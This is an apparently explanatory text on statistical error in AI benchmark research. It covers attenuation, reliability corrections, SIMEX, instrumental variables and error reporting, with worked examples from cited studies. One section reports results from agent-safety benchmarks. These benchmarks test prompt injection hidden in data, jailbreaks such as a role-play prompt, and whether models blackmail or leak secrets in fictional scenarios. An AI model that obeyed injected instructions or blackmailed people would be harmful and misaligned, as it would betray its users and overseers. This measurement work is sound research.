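Correlations can depend on the scoring rule even when the test stays the same. Ren and colleagues used two measures of calibration, or how well models' confidence matched their accuracy, on MMLU. The Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a measure that compares stated confidence with accuracy at each confidence level correlated at 0.20. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it isn't suited to comparing models on calibration alone.

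### The 2026 audit of agent-safety benchmarks

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran up to 22 newer models, released in 2024 and 2025 by nine developers, on four safety benchmarks for agents. R-Judge tests whether a model recognises unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' work. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. They measured capability as the average of standardised results on MMLU and GPQA-Diamond.

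They also measured three outcomes outside these benchmarks. The first was success on 40 ordinary customer-service tasks. The second, which they call misalignment safety, was how often a model avoided blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. The third was how well a model refused harmful requests that used jailbreaks, prompts written to get around its safety training.

More capable models did better on the ordinary tasks, with a correlation of 0.60, but seemed to do worse on misalignment safety, with a correlation of −0.45 across 21 models. When Wang and colleagues added 19 models, the latter correlation weakened to −0.16 across all 40.

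Measurement noise is a poor explanation for this change. The misalignment score had a reliability of 0.70, estimated by comparing the blackmail and leaking scenarios, and the capability tests had split-half reliabilities of at least 0.96. Noise at these levels would multiply a correlation by $\sqrt{0.70 \times 0.96}$, or 0.82, so the true correlations would be about −0.55 and −0.20. For noise alone to turn −0.55 into −0.16, the reliability of the misalignment score would have to drop to 0.09 in the larger group. That is implausible, because each model's score had a standard error of at most 5 points, while the standard deviation across models was 26.

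Chance in which models were sampled is a better explanation. The 95% interval for the first correlation ran from −0.85 to +0.09. Among the 19 new models alone, the correlation was +0.07, which differs from −0.45 by only about 1.6 standard errors. The interval for the change between the two panels also includes zero. The data are compatible with newer models really being different, with no change, and with a true correlation near zero throughout.

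The mix of developers doesn't explain the change by itself. When Wang and colleagues drew groups of 21 models from the larger panel with the original mix of developers, the median correlation was −0.17. The correlation did vary between developers, from +0.71 among five Anthropic models to −1.00 among four from Mistral, but groups this small can produce extreme correlations by chance. Four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a perfect correlation, positive or negative, would occur by chance one time in twelve.

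The same audit shows that correlations calculated from only a few models can be misleading. With seven models, R-Judge and AgentHarm seemed to conflict, with a correlation of −0.64 between recognising safe behaviour and refusing harmful tasks. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, which is also how often that happens with seven unrelated pairs of numbers.

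Missing answers can produce errors that correlate with capability. On InjecAgent, weaker models more often gave output that the scorer couldn't use, and the share of usable output correlated with capability at 0.55. Llama 3.1 8B gave usable output on 116 of 300 items and resisted the attack in 32% of those. Counting unusable output as safe would make weaker models look safer. It would raise Llama's score from 32% to 74%, while o3-mini, which always gave usable output, would stay at 87%. Wang and colleagues tried several rules for scoring unusable output and found that the choice changed the size of their adjusted correlations but not their conclusions.

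### Two tests that agree

After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found one strong relationship, a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm scores and jailbreak safety across 19 models. Resampling whole developers gave a 95% interval from 0.17 to 0.97, so the relationship is probably real but could be weak.

Noise in the capability control can't account for much of it, because capability correlated with jailbreak safety at only 0.08 in the original panel, which left very little confounding to remove. However, the capability score covers knowledge and reasoning, not skill with tools. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so agents that use tools poorly could get good safety scores, and adjusting for MMLU and GPQA wouldn't fully correct for that.

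Shared judges are another possible cause, since OpenAI models graded both tests. The high split-half reliabilities don't rule this out, because a judge that favours a model favours it on both halves. Wang and colleagues checked by having a Gemini model grade the AgentHarm answers for refusals. The correlation was still 0.67 with these grades, so a bias unique to OpenAI's judges explains little of the result.

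Two models had no usable AgentHarm score. The correlation stayed between 0.46 and 0.78 whatever scores Wang and colleagues filled in for them, but the interval would have included zero if both had scored 0.90. Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so their agreement is evidence that each measures compliance, but it is little evidence about safety in general. AgentHarm's adjusted correlation with misalignment safety was only 0.13.

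### Ceiling effects

Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.50 between AgentHarm and jailbreak safety when they used only one jailbreak, a role-play prompt called AIM. Under AIM, 11 of the 22 models refused every request and got the maximum score, which hid any differences in safety among them. When Wang and colleagues averaged over three jailbreaks, no model had the maximum score, and the correlation rose to 0.72.

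A ceiling always lowers the scores of the best models, so unlike independent noise, it biases a slope even when it affects only the outcome. If both variables follow a normal distribution, the ceiling multiplies the slope by the share of models below it, so the slope halves when half the models score the maximum. Rank correlations fall less. Tying the top half of the models would lower a rank correlation of 0.72 to about 0.67.

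The ceiling therefore explains only part of the drop to 0.50. The rest could be due to chance, since there were only 19 models, or to something particular to AIM. Wang and colleagues also analysed the three jailbreaks separately, and the two other than AIM gave correlations of 0.70 and 0.62.

A test on which nearly all models do well has the same weakness, even if few reach the maximum score. The audit also used XSTest, which includes openly harmful requests. Every model refused between 83% and 100% of these requests, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points. A weak correlation with such a test is almost uninformative because the models' scores barely differ.

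### Capability and time horizons

Attenuation is also relevant to the relationship Ho and colleagues found between their capability estimates and the time horizons measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents. They fitted the line on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest, with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 0.85. The GPQA-Diamond benchmark alone gave 0.75. FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, gave 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon.

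If the errors in the two measures are independent, an $R^2$ of 0.85 limits how much attenuation can have flattened the slope. The observed $R^2$ is the true $R^2$ multiplied by both reliabilities, so neither reliability can be much below 0.85, and the true slope is at most about 18% steeper than the estimate. In Ho and colleagues' fit, one unit of capability multiplies the time horizon by $e^{3.69}$, and frontier capability rises by 0.55 units a year. These figures imply that time horizons double every 4.1 months, or every 3.5 months with the steepest slope that attenuation allows.

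The errors may not be independent, since a model that is especially good at programming scores higher on both measures. Both measures also rise over time, which could produce most of the fit. If release date explained 90% of the variance in each, and the residuals were uncorrelated, the two would still have an $R^2$ of 0.81. A stricter test would remove the time trend from both and check whether models that are unusually capable for their release date also have unusually long time horizons.

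### Errors that change with release date

In a regression of scores on release date, only the scores are noisy, because researchers know the dates exactly. This noise doesn't attenuate the slope, but the slope is right only if the errors are uncorrelated with release date. For example, if the newest models' scores are too high, progress looks faster than it is.

This happened with METR's time horizons. For each model, METR fits a curve that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR (2026) disclosed in March that its software had included a penalty that made every curve slightly too flat. The penalty tended to shorten the time horizons of weak models and lengthened those of strong models. Correcting the mistake lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

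The effect of this error on the trend depends on the length of the period. Suppose time horizons appear to double every four months, but the measurements overestimate them by an amount that grows steadily from zero at the start of the period to 25% at the end. A 20% correction removes the final error, which is about a third of a doubling. The corrected doubling time is then 4.2 months if the period is two years, and 5.1 months if it is six months. This kind of error therefore affects a claim that progress has recently sped up much more than a claim about the long-run trend.

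Other defensible choices change recent values more. When METR tried different curves, recent 50% time horizons fell by up to 35%, while 80% time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time, rose by up to 100%. The choice of curve can therefore change how similar the two trends look. Most of these results stayed within METR's published intervals, which often range from half the estimate to twice the estimate.

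The values are sensitive because the strongest models are near the upper limit of what the test can measure. No task was longer than 30 hours, so there are few results showing where a strong model starts to fail, and the fit relies on the assumed shape of the curve. METR tested this on Claude Opus 4.6, then the top model it had measured, by refitting the curve as if the model had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its time horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had only improved. Removing the failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

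Noise in the task lengths also flattens the curves. This is ordinary attenuation, because task length is the predictor in METR's fit. METR found that 80% of estimated lengths are within a factor of four of the true value. If true lengths were evenly spread on a log scale from one second to 30 hours, that much noise would give the estimates a reliability of 0.91 overall, but only 0.47 among tasks longer than an hour. Measured times are also scarcest for long tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest (METR, 2026).

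METR roughly estimates that removing this noise could lower Opus 4.6's time horizon by 25 to 40%, though it calls the size of the effect very uncertain. The noise made no substantial difference to the 50% time horizon for models before Opus 4.5. The error is again largest for the newest models, so it makes the trend too steep.

Release dates cause a different problem in studies of whether models have become safer at a given level of capability. These studies regress safety on release date and a capability score, which are closely related. Suppose the two correlate at 0.9, only capability affects safety, and the capability score has a reliability of 0.8. The formula for a noisy control then gives release date a coefficient of 0.51 and capability a coefficient of 0.43. The passage of time, or whatever developers learned during it, would appear to explain more of the improvement than capability,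 even though capability caused all of it. Even with a reliability of 0.95, release date would still get a coefficient of 0.20.

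## How can a regression be corrected for noisy scores?

Suppose a researcher regresses an outcome on a capability score and finds a slope of 0.8. The score has a reliability of 0.8, so if its errors are independent noise, the true slope is 1. As in the previous section, the true scores have a variance of 1, the errors have a variance of 0.25, and everything else that affects the outcome has a variance of 0.25. Several methods can recover the true slope, and they differ mainly in what the researcher has to know about the errors.

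### Dividing by the reliability

Noise multiplies the slope by the reliability, so the simplest correction is to divide by it:

$$\hat b_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{\hat b}{\rho} = \frac{0.8}{0.8} = 1$$

This correction, called disattenuation, divides both the slope and its standard error by 0.8. With 25 models, the standard error rises from 0.12 to 0.15, and the 95% interval for the slope changes from 0.56–1.04 to 0.71–1.29. The ratio of the slope to its standard error stays the same, so the correction can't make an insignificant result significant.

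These figures assume that the researcher knows the reliability exactly. If the reliability were estimated by testing 25 other models twice, its standard error would be about 0.07, which would raise the standard error of the corrected slope from 0.15 to 0.17. With 400 models in the regression, the slope's standard error would rise from 0.04 to 0.10. Adding more models to the regression would then hardly reduce it, because most of the uncertainty comes from the reliability estimate.

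The reliability also has to describe the models in the regression. In the previous section, a true slope of 1 came out as 0.36 among models near the top of the market. Dividing by 0.84, the test's reliability among varied models, would raise it only to 0.43. It is safer to subtract the error variance from the variance of the observed scores:

$$\hat b_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) - \mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

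Among the top models, the observed variance is 25 and the error variance is 16. Subtracting the error variance from the observed variance leaves a true variance of 9, and the corrected slope is 1.

Subtraction also works when the regression includes other variables, but division does not. In the previous section, an irrelevant policy got a coefficient of 0.17 because the capability control was noisy, while capability's own coefficient fell to 0.72. Dividing 0.72 by the reliability of 0.8 gives only 0.90 and leaves the policy's coefficient at 0.17. Jerzak and Jessee (2026), in *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors*, give the reason: once other variables are in the regression, what matters is the size of the noise relative to the variance in capability that those variables don't explain. Here that variance is 0.64, and $0.64/(0.64+0.25)$ is 0.72. Subtracting 0.25 from the variance of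 the capability score corrects both coefficients at once:

$$1 = (1.25 - 0.25)\,b_X + 0.6\,b_P, \qquad 0.6 = 0.6\,b_X + b_P$$

The solution is 1 for capability and 0 for the policy.

### Corrected correlations

To correct a correlation, the researcher divides the observed value by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. This turns the previous section's observed correlation of 0.45 back into 0.6. But if the observed correlation is 0.7 and the reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.7, the corrected value is 1.08, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1.

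A corrected correlation above 1 may be due to chance, especially with few models. It can also mean that the reliability estimates are too low, as Cronbach's alpha often is, or that the two scores share errors that raised the observed correlation. Reporting the value as 1 hides the problem, which may also affect corrected values below 1.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much meaningless text changed each model's accuracy on each question, and used the correction to check whether noise had hidden a correlation between models' changes. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. But they had measured each change from only 20 answers with the text and 20 without, so noise could have pushed a real correlation towards zero. To estimate reliability, they split each model's answers into random halves and correlated the changes measured in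 each half. After the Spearman–Brown adjustment, the reliability was at least 0.75 for every model, so a true correlation of 0.30 would still have appeared as 0.22 or more. The 95% interval for the average ran from −0.02 to 0.02, so even the corrected average can't be much above 0.03.

The argument is weaker for the other benchmarks, where Zhang and colleagues describe the reliabilities as comparable. On GPQA, the half-sample correlations of 0.22 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.32 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro imply reliabilities of 0.36 and 0.48. If the true correlation between these two models were 0.30, the measured correlation would be only 0.13.

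Noise also inflated a correlation in their study, between a model's uncertainty on a question and the amount of change on that question. The correlation was 0.66 when Zhang and colleagues calculated both partly from the same answers, but it fell to 0.21 with separate answers for each. Because they had so few answers per question, even a perfect relationship would have shown a correlation of only about 0.43, so the corrected value is roughly 0.5 (0.21 divided by 0.43).

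### When the reliability estimates are poor

The correction can reverse a conclusion if the reliabilities are wrong. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) gave language models a student's answers to one psychological questionnaire and had them predict the same student's answers to six others. They compared the correlations between traits in the models' answers with those in the answers of 272 students. In this comparison, a slope above 1 means that the models exaggerate how strongly the traits are correlated in humans.

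Noise in the students' answers weakens the human correlations, which would make the models appear to exaggerate them, so Hsu and colleagues corrected the human correlations using Cronbach's alpha. The average slope for models with at least 7 billion parameters was 0.79 across all 16 subscales, which suggests that these models understate the relationships. The average slope rose to 1.30 when only the five subscales with an alpha of at least 0.8 were included.

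They trust the higher value. Four of the subscales had only two items each and alphas between 0.30 and 0.60, which they consider underestimates. For a pair of subscales with alphas of 0.30 and 0.60, the correction would multiply the correlation by 2.4. But leaving out those four subscales raised the average slope only from 0.79 to 0.92. Most of the increase came from leaving out four more subscales with respectable alphas, between 0.7 and 0.8. The remaining five subscales form only ten pairs, so the change may partly reflect which traits were left. A separate analysis of the seven whole questionnaires gave 1.26, which supports the higher value, although it also combines different traits into one score.

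### Simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX)

If random noise flattens a slope, adding more noise should flatten it further. SIMEX, which J. R. Cook and Leonard Stefanski introduced in 1994, measures how fast this happens and works backwards to a score without noise. The researcher adds simulated noise to the scores, refits the regression, and repeats this many times at each noise level to average out chance. In the example, with $\zeta$ for the added noise variance as a multiple of the original 0.25, the slope is

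$$b(\zeta) = \frac{1}{1 + 0.25\,(1+\zeta)}$$

With no added noise, the slope is 0.80. Adding as much noise as the score already contains lowers it to 0.67, and adding twice that amount lowers it to 0.57. The researcher fits a curve through these points and extends it to $\zeta = -1$, where the total noise would be zero and the formula gives a slope of exactly 1.

In practice, the researcher has to choose the shape of the curve. If the true slope is 1, a straight line through the three points gives 0.91 and a quadratic gives 0.97. The shortfall is greater for noisier scores, and at a reliability of 0.5 the quadratic gives only 0.75.

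For an ordinary regression line, SIMEX has little advantage over subtracting the error variance. It is more useful for complicated regressions, such as those with a yes-or-no outcome or with data grouped by developer, where there may be no simple formula for the bias. The researcher still needs to know the error variance, and the errors must be independent of the true scores and the outcome.

Ivey, Field and Xiao (2026), in *What Makes a Good Response?*, applied SIMEX to variables scored by an AI judge. They had GPT-5.4 rate 16,940 answers from research interviews on seven characteristics, such as clarity and relevance to the study's research question. It also rated how much each answer had contributed to the study's published findings. The correction raised the coefficient on relevance from 0.922 to 1.320. Dividing 0.922 by 0.69, the judge's agreement with human raters on relevance, gives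 about the same result.

The coefficient on spontaneity, or how much an answer adds beyond the question, fell from 0.093 to 0.002 after the correction, much like the coefficient on the irrelevant policy in the earlier example. Spontaneous answers may also tend to be relevant, in which case a regression with a noisy measure of relevance attributes part of relevance's effect to spontaneity. Ivey and colleagues describe the corrected results as consistent with the originals. Relevance did remain by far the strongest predictor, but three of the seven significant predictors were no longer significant.

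The corrected values are still uncertain because GPT-5.4 rated both the predictors and the outcome. Ivey and colleagues examined the largest disagreements between the judge and human raters and found that the judge rated short answers lower on most characteristics. An error that lowers both relevance and contribution creates a false relationship between them, and SIMEX makes it larger. If the errors in the score and the outcome had a covariance of 0.1 in the 0.8 example, the uncorrected slope would be $1.1/1.25$, or 0.88, and a full correction for noise would give 1.1.

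### Using one measurement as an instrument for another

With two measurements of the same capability, the researcher doesn't need to know the error variance. Suppose the researcher splits a benchmark's items into halves, with scores $X_1 = T + E_1$ and $X_2 = T + E_2$, and the two errors are unrelated. The slope is then

$$\hat b_{IV} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y, X_2)}{\mathrm{Cov}(X_1, X_2)} \;\to\; \frac{b\,\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T)} = b$$

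The second half serves as an instrument, a variable that is related to the true score but not to the error in the first half. Equivalently, the researcher predicts each model's score on the first half from its score on the second, then regresses the outcome on these predictions, which luck on the first half can't influence.

Each half has an error variance of 0.5, so an ordinary regression on one half would give a slope of 0.67. Using the other half as an instrument raises the slope to 1. With 25 models, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.21. Swapping the halves and averaging the two estimates lowers the standard error to 0.18, compared with 0.15 when the researcher knows the reliability.

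The correction works only if the halves don't share errors. Suppose 0.1 of the whole test's error variance comes from a prompt template that suits some models better than others. Both halves use the template, so the denominator becomes 1.1 and the corrected slope is 0.91. Dividing by a split-half reliability gives the same wrong answer, because the template's effect raises that reliability just as real differences between models would.

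### A second AI rater as the instrument

The two measurements can also come from different raters. In *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed*, Espinal Maya (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 score 18,796 work tasks on how much generative AI could help with them, then averaged the scores for each occupation and used the averages to predict wages. The slope was 0.080. Using scores from Claude Sonnet 4 as an instrument for the Haiku scores raised the slope to 0.100.

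Espinal Maya regards this as the increase expected from measurement error. But the attenuation factor of 0.88, estimated from the disagreement between the two raters, implies a slope of only 0.091, an increase of 14%. The observed increase was 25%, so random noise explains the direction of the change better than its size.

The raters may also share errors, in which case the corrected slope is still too low. On 114 tasks, Haiku's scores correlated at 0.77 with Sonnet's but at only 0.41 with those of GPT-4o-mini, a model from another developer. Sonnet's and GPT-4o-mini's scores correlated at 0.31. Espinal Maya concludes that models from the same family make better instruments. A higher correlation does make an instrument stronger, but the correlation between the two Claude models may come partly from shared errors.

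Alternatively, GPT-4o-mini may be a noisier rater. If all three raters' errors were independent, Haiku's reliability would be $0.77 \times 0.41/0.31$, or 1.02. With 114 tasks, chance could easily explain why this is slightly above the maximum of 1. The correlations are therefore compatible with either explanation.

A second rater also can't correct a scale that the first rater has stretched or squeezed. If a judge turns a real difference of 1 point into 0.8 points, the corrected slope per judge point is $1/0.8 = 1.25$ times the slope per real point. This matters when researchers interpret a judge's points as if people had awarded them. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 AI-judge setups with workers' ratings of AI-written answers to workplace tasks. Most judges ranked the answers better than chance, but the share they rated above the threshold for acceptable work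 ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, compared with 61.1% for the workers.

### Splitting the source data

Many scores come from a large body of text or answers, which the researcher can divide to create two measurements. In *When Predictions Become Regressors*, Canen and Enamorado (2026) apply a model to independent parts of the source data and use the resulting scores as instruments for each other. This method doesn't require a sample of correct labels. They re-examined a study of how German parliamentarians reacted to speeches with language more typical of women. The study measured this language with a topic model, a statistical method that finds themes in text, and reported that such speeches drew fewer reactions. For most outcomes, the correction made the effect 50–100% larger. If noise caused the whole difference, the original measure had a reliability between 0.5 and 0.67.

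The method corrects only for errors that differ between the parts. Canen and Enamorado treat the model's average output as the quantity of interest, so a bias that affects every part remains. They also say the errors must be uncorrelated across measures, which may fail because of how the predictions are made or how the data are structured. The corresponding method for a benchmark is to split the items. This removes noise from the choice of items but leaves the effects of a shared judge or prompt.

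### Why standardized scores need a different correction

Latent variables have no natural unit, so researchers often rescale the estimated scores to have a standard deviation of 1. Jerzak and Jessee show that the usual instrumental-variable correction then overcorrects. In the example, the true scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the scores on each half of the benchmark have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1.5}$, or 1.22. Rescaling a half to a standard deviation of 1 removes some of the attenuation by raising the slope on that half from 0.67 to 0.82. The instrumental-variable correction still adjusts for the full attenuation, so it gives a slope of 1.22 instead of 1.

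The 1.22 is correct as the effect of one standard deviation in the noisy scores. The mistake is to treat it as the effect of one standard deviation in true capability. To get the latter, Jerzak and Jessee divide the ordinary slope by the square root of the correlation $r_{12}$ between the halves:

$$\hat b_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{\hat b}{\sqrt{r_{12}}} = \frac{0.82}{\sqrt{0.67}} = 1$$

Espinal Maya advises researchers to standardize scores before using a second rater as an instrument. If the occupation scores were standardized, the corrected slope per standard deviation of the true quantity would be about $\sqrt{0.080 \times 0.100}$, or 0.089, rather than 0.100.

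### A precedent in company sustainability ratings

Finance researchers have faced this problem with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance performance. Agencies often disagree about the same company, so a regression of stock returns on one agency's ratings gives too flat a slope. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel, Anna Pavlova and Roberto Rigobon used other agencies' ratings as instruments and found a stronger relationship between ratings and stock returns than in the uncorrected regressions.

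For example, researchers could use the same method to study whether AI companies with better safety ratings have fewer incidents. They would need at least two sets of ratings with unrelated errors. The Future of Life Institute's index and SaferAI's ratings probably don't meet this requirement, because they share indicators. Even raters who never communicate may make related errors, since they may read the same company reports and all mark down a company that publishes little. With three or more raters, researchers can check whether different instruments give the same slope. Different slopes suggest that some raters share errors, but the check can't detect an error common to all of them.

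Sample size is the larger obstacle. Sustainability agencies rate thousands of companies, while the July 2026 safety index covered nine. With nine companies and two ratings as noisy as the half-tests above, the corrected slope would have a standard error of about 0.3 and a 95% interval from 0.4 to 1.6.

### Estimating the scores and the regression together

A joint latent-variable model treats capability as unknown and estimates it in the same step as the slope. With several benchmarks and an outcome, it combines the factor model from earlier with a regression:

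$$X_{mb} = \mu_b + \lambda_b\,\theta_m + \varepsilon_{mb}, \qquad Y_m = a + b\,\theta_m + u_m$$

The correlations among benchmarks show how much of each score is noise, and the relationship between the benchmarks and the outcome then determines the slope $b$. Joint estimation fits all of these relationships at once, so the interval for $b$ reflects uncertainty about the scores. Jerzak and Jessee consider it the gold standard whenever it is feasible.

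A joint model uses both the score and the outcome to estimate capability. Suppose an AI model's score is 1 point above average and its outcome is 2 points above average. With the example's variances and a slope of 1, the best estimate of its capability is 0.8 from the score alone and $(4 \times 1 + 4 \times 2)/9$, or 1.33, from the score and the outcome. Each 4 is the precision of one measurement ($1/0.25$), and the 9 is the sum of those two precisions and a precision of 1 for the spread of true scores. Using the outcome is reasonable if the regression equation is right. If the outcome is a safety score and the equation is wrong, errors in the equation also distort the capability estimates.

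The researcher needs each model's results on the individual benchmarks, not just a published total, and has to specify how capability produces both those results and the outcome. The basic joint model also assumes that $\varepsilon$ and $u$ are unrelated, so a judge that favours the same models in both the benchmarks and the outcome biases $b$ here too.

### Berkson error

The errors discussed so far are classical errors, where $X = T + E$ and the error is unrelated to the true score. Joseph Berkson described another kind in 1950, where

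$$T = X + E$$

and the error is unrelated to the recorded score. For example, a researcher might plan training runs at several compute budgets and record the planned budgets, while the compute actually used varies randomly around each plan. Runs with a recorded budget of 100 units use 100 on average, and those recorded at 200 use 200. In a regression on the recorded budget, Berkson error makes the slope less precise but leaves it correct on average.

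A researcher can turn classical error into Berkson error by shrinking the scores towards their average. In the 0.8 example, the researcher would record a score 2 points above average as 1.6 points above. The recorded value is then right on average, and the slope becomes 1. This is another way of dividing by the reliability, and it has the same weakness when the regression includes other variables. Multiplying every score by 0.8 would not change the irrelevant policy's coefficient of 0.17. To correct that coefficient, the researcher would need to estimate each model's capability from both its score and the policy.

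Scores from a Bayesian model are not always shrunk in this way. The ECI uses a flat prior, which does not shrink its scores, so their errors are closer to classical than to Berkson.

### Posterior draws that ignore the outcome

Bayesian models produce many plausible values for each score, called posterior draws. Researchers often run the regression once for each set of draws and average the slopes, but Jerzak and Jessee show that this leaves the attenuation in place and often makes it worse. The procedure is meant to carry the uncertainty in the scores into the regression, and the Varieties of Democracy project, which rates countries, provides draws of its scores for this purpose.

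The problem arises when the draws come from a model that never used the outcome. In the example, each draw is the shrunk score plus random variation:

$$D = 0.8X + \xi, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(D) = 0.8 + 0.2 = 1$$

The draws have the same variance as the true scores, but their random part $\xi$ is unrelated to the outcome. The covariance between $D$ and $Y$ and the slope are therefore both 0.8 instead of 1. Averaging over a million draws gives a very precise estimate of 0.8. Using the shrunk scores without $\xi$ would have given a slope of 1.

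With a flat prior the result is worse, because each draw adds noise to a score that already contains error. The variance of the draws is $1 + 0.25 + 0.25$, and the slope falls to 0.67. A researcher who regressed a safety outcome on draws of the ECI would have this problem, since Epoch AI fits the index only to benchmark results.

Including the outcome when drawing the scores gives the correct slope, because the draws then have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 1 with the outcome. A joint model does this automatically. Multiple over-imputation approximates it by taking each score's estimate and uncertainty from the measurement model, then using them and the outcome to draw new values.

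### Comparing the methods

The table shows what each method gives on average in the example, where the true slope is 1.

| Method | Slope | What the researcher needs | Main cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.80 | Nothing | Any noise in the score |
| Dividing by reliability | 1.00 | The reliability among these models | A poor reliability estimate, or other variables in the regression |
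| Subtracting the error variance | 1.00 | The error variance | Sources of error left out of that variance |
| SIMEX with a quadratic curve | 0.97 | The error variance | The wrong curve, especially for noisy scores |
| One half as an instrument for the other | 1.00 | Two sets of scores | Errors shared by both sets |
| The same instrument, with standardized scores | 1.22 | Two sets of scores | Rescaling |
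| Jerzak and Jessee's correction for standardized scores | 1.00 | Two sets of scores | Errors shared by both sets |
| Joint latent-variable model | 1.00 | Detailed results and a model of both scores and outcome | A wrong model |
| Draws that ignore the outcome | 0.80 (0.67 with a flat prior) | Posterior draws | The missing outcome |

A researcher with item-level results and several judges can often use generalizability theory to estimate the error variance and subtract it. Two sets of scores are more useful when the size of the error is unknown but the sets have different sources of error.

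### Is correction feasible with 20 to 40 models?

Correcting a slope removes bias but adds variance, so with few models the corrected estimate can be further from the truth than the original. The next table gives the typical total error (bias and standard error combined) in the example. The corrected figures use each of two halves as an instrument for the other.

| Independent models | Uncorrected slope | Corrected slope |
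|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

In the table, the correction starts to help at about a dozen independent models. It probably takes a few more in practice, because the formulas assume large samples and understate how widely instrumental-variable estimates can vary in small ones.

Forty models from a few developers are not forty independent models. If each developer contributes $m$ models, the variance of a slope grows by a factor of about

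$$1 + (m-1)\,r_x\,r_u$$

where $r_x$ and $r_u$ are the correlations between models from the same developer in the predictor and in the unexplained part of the outcome. Suppose 40 models come from five developers and $r_u$ is 0.5. If $r_x$ is 0.3 for capability, the sample is worth about 20 independent models, and correcting the slope on capability still helps a little. For a safety policy that each developer applies to all its models, $r_x$ is 1 and the sample is worth about 9. No correction for noise can make up for having only five policies to compare.

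Hsu and colleagues' study of 14 model variants from two families shows how little a small group of related models can establish. Variants whose internal representations better matched the human trait structure also tended to exaggerate human correlations more, with a correlation of 0.68 (95% interval 0.19 to 0.87). Hsu and colleagues caution that this result doesn't extend to unrelated families. If the two measures had reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, the correction would raise the correlation to 0.91 and widen the interval to 0.25 to 1.16, even though a correlation can't exceed 1.

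Correction can also fail when the scores are too noisy. The example test has a reliability of 0.36 among nearly equal models, so its two halves correlate at only 0.22. With 20 such models, the observed correlation between the halves would be negative nearly one time in five, and the corrected slope would then usually have the wrong sign. Lyu and Thompson found an even lower reliability, 0.093, when they averaged workers' ratings by occupation and compared two halves of the data. Correcting for noise in one variable with that reliability would raise any observed correlation above 0.31 to more than 1. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about 39 times as many ratings, according to the Spearman–Brown formula.

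The number of scores can also be misleading. Lyu and Thompson's 33 judge setups come from six model families and differ in settings such as prompts and fine-tuning. Lyu and Thompson describe them as related conditions rather than independent replications. If two setups from the same family were used as a score and its instrument, any error common to that family would remain uncorrected.

A researcher can reduce shared errors by making the two measurements differ in more than their items. One half could use one prompt template and a judge from OpenAI, and the other half a different template and a judge from Google. In the template example, the two halves would no longer share the error variance of 0.1, and the corrected slope would rise from 0.91 to 1. Comparing this slope with the one from two halves that share a template and judge shows roughly how much the shared errors matter, although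 with 20 models chance could easily hide a difference of that size.

Some errors, such as the advantage from training on leaked questions, affect both halves however the researcher divides the test. The researcher can repeat the analysis leaving out one developer at a time to see whether the slope depends on any one of them, but this can't correct an advantage that several developers share. Correcting a shared advantage requires new questions that none of the models could have seen in training.

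## How should a score and its uncertainty be reported?

Most corrections for noise need information that only the publisher of a score can supply, such as the error variance or the results on each item. Researchers usually have to work without it, because few benchmark results come with even a simple error bar.

### Current practice

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. That figure is noisy, because when second reviewers checked 46 of the papers, agreement averaged 0.52 across the review's questions, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also can't show whether practice has improved since Miller published advice on error bars in November 2024.

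Smaller surveys of neighbouring fields found similar gaps. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) found that 21 of 28 reports of results had no measure of variability. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) found no such measure in 18 of 46 cases, and a plus-or-minus figure whose meaning was unclear in another 10.

Test settings are often missing too. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiled 101,843 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the prompt template. Its data come partly from a community repository, so some of these settings may be public but missing from the records.

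For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation had reported a score, which leaves readers nothing to check it against. When several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

In one such disagreement, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a claimed accuracy of 65% on GPQA Diamond, but Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%, plus or minus 3 points. Both scores come from the same 198 questions, so the choice of questions can't explain the gap. Even if the 65% came from a single run, the standard error of the difference from run-to-run noise would be only about 2.5 points by Wang's curve, compared with a gap of 10 points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings but can't identify the exact cause, because benchmark administrators often don't publish their prompts and temperatures.

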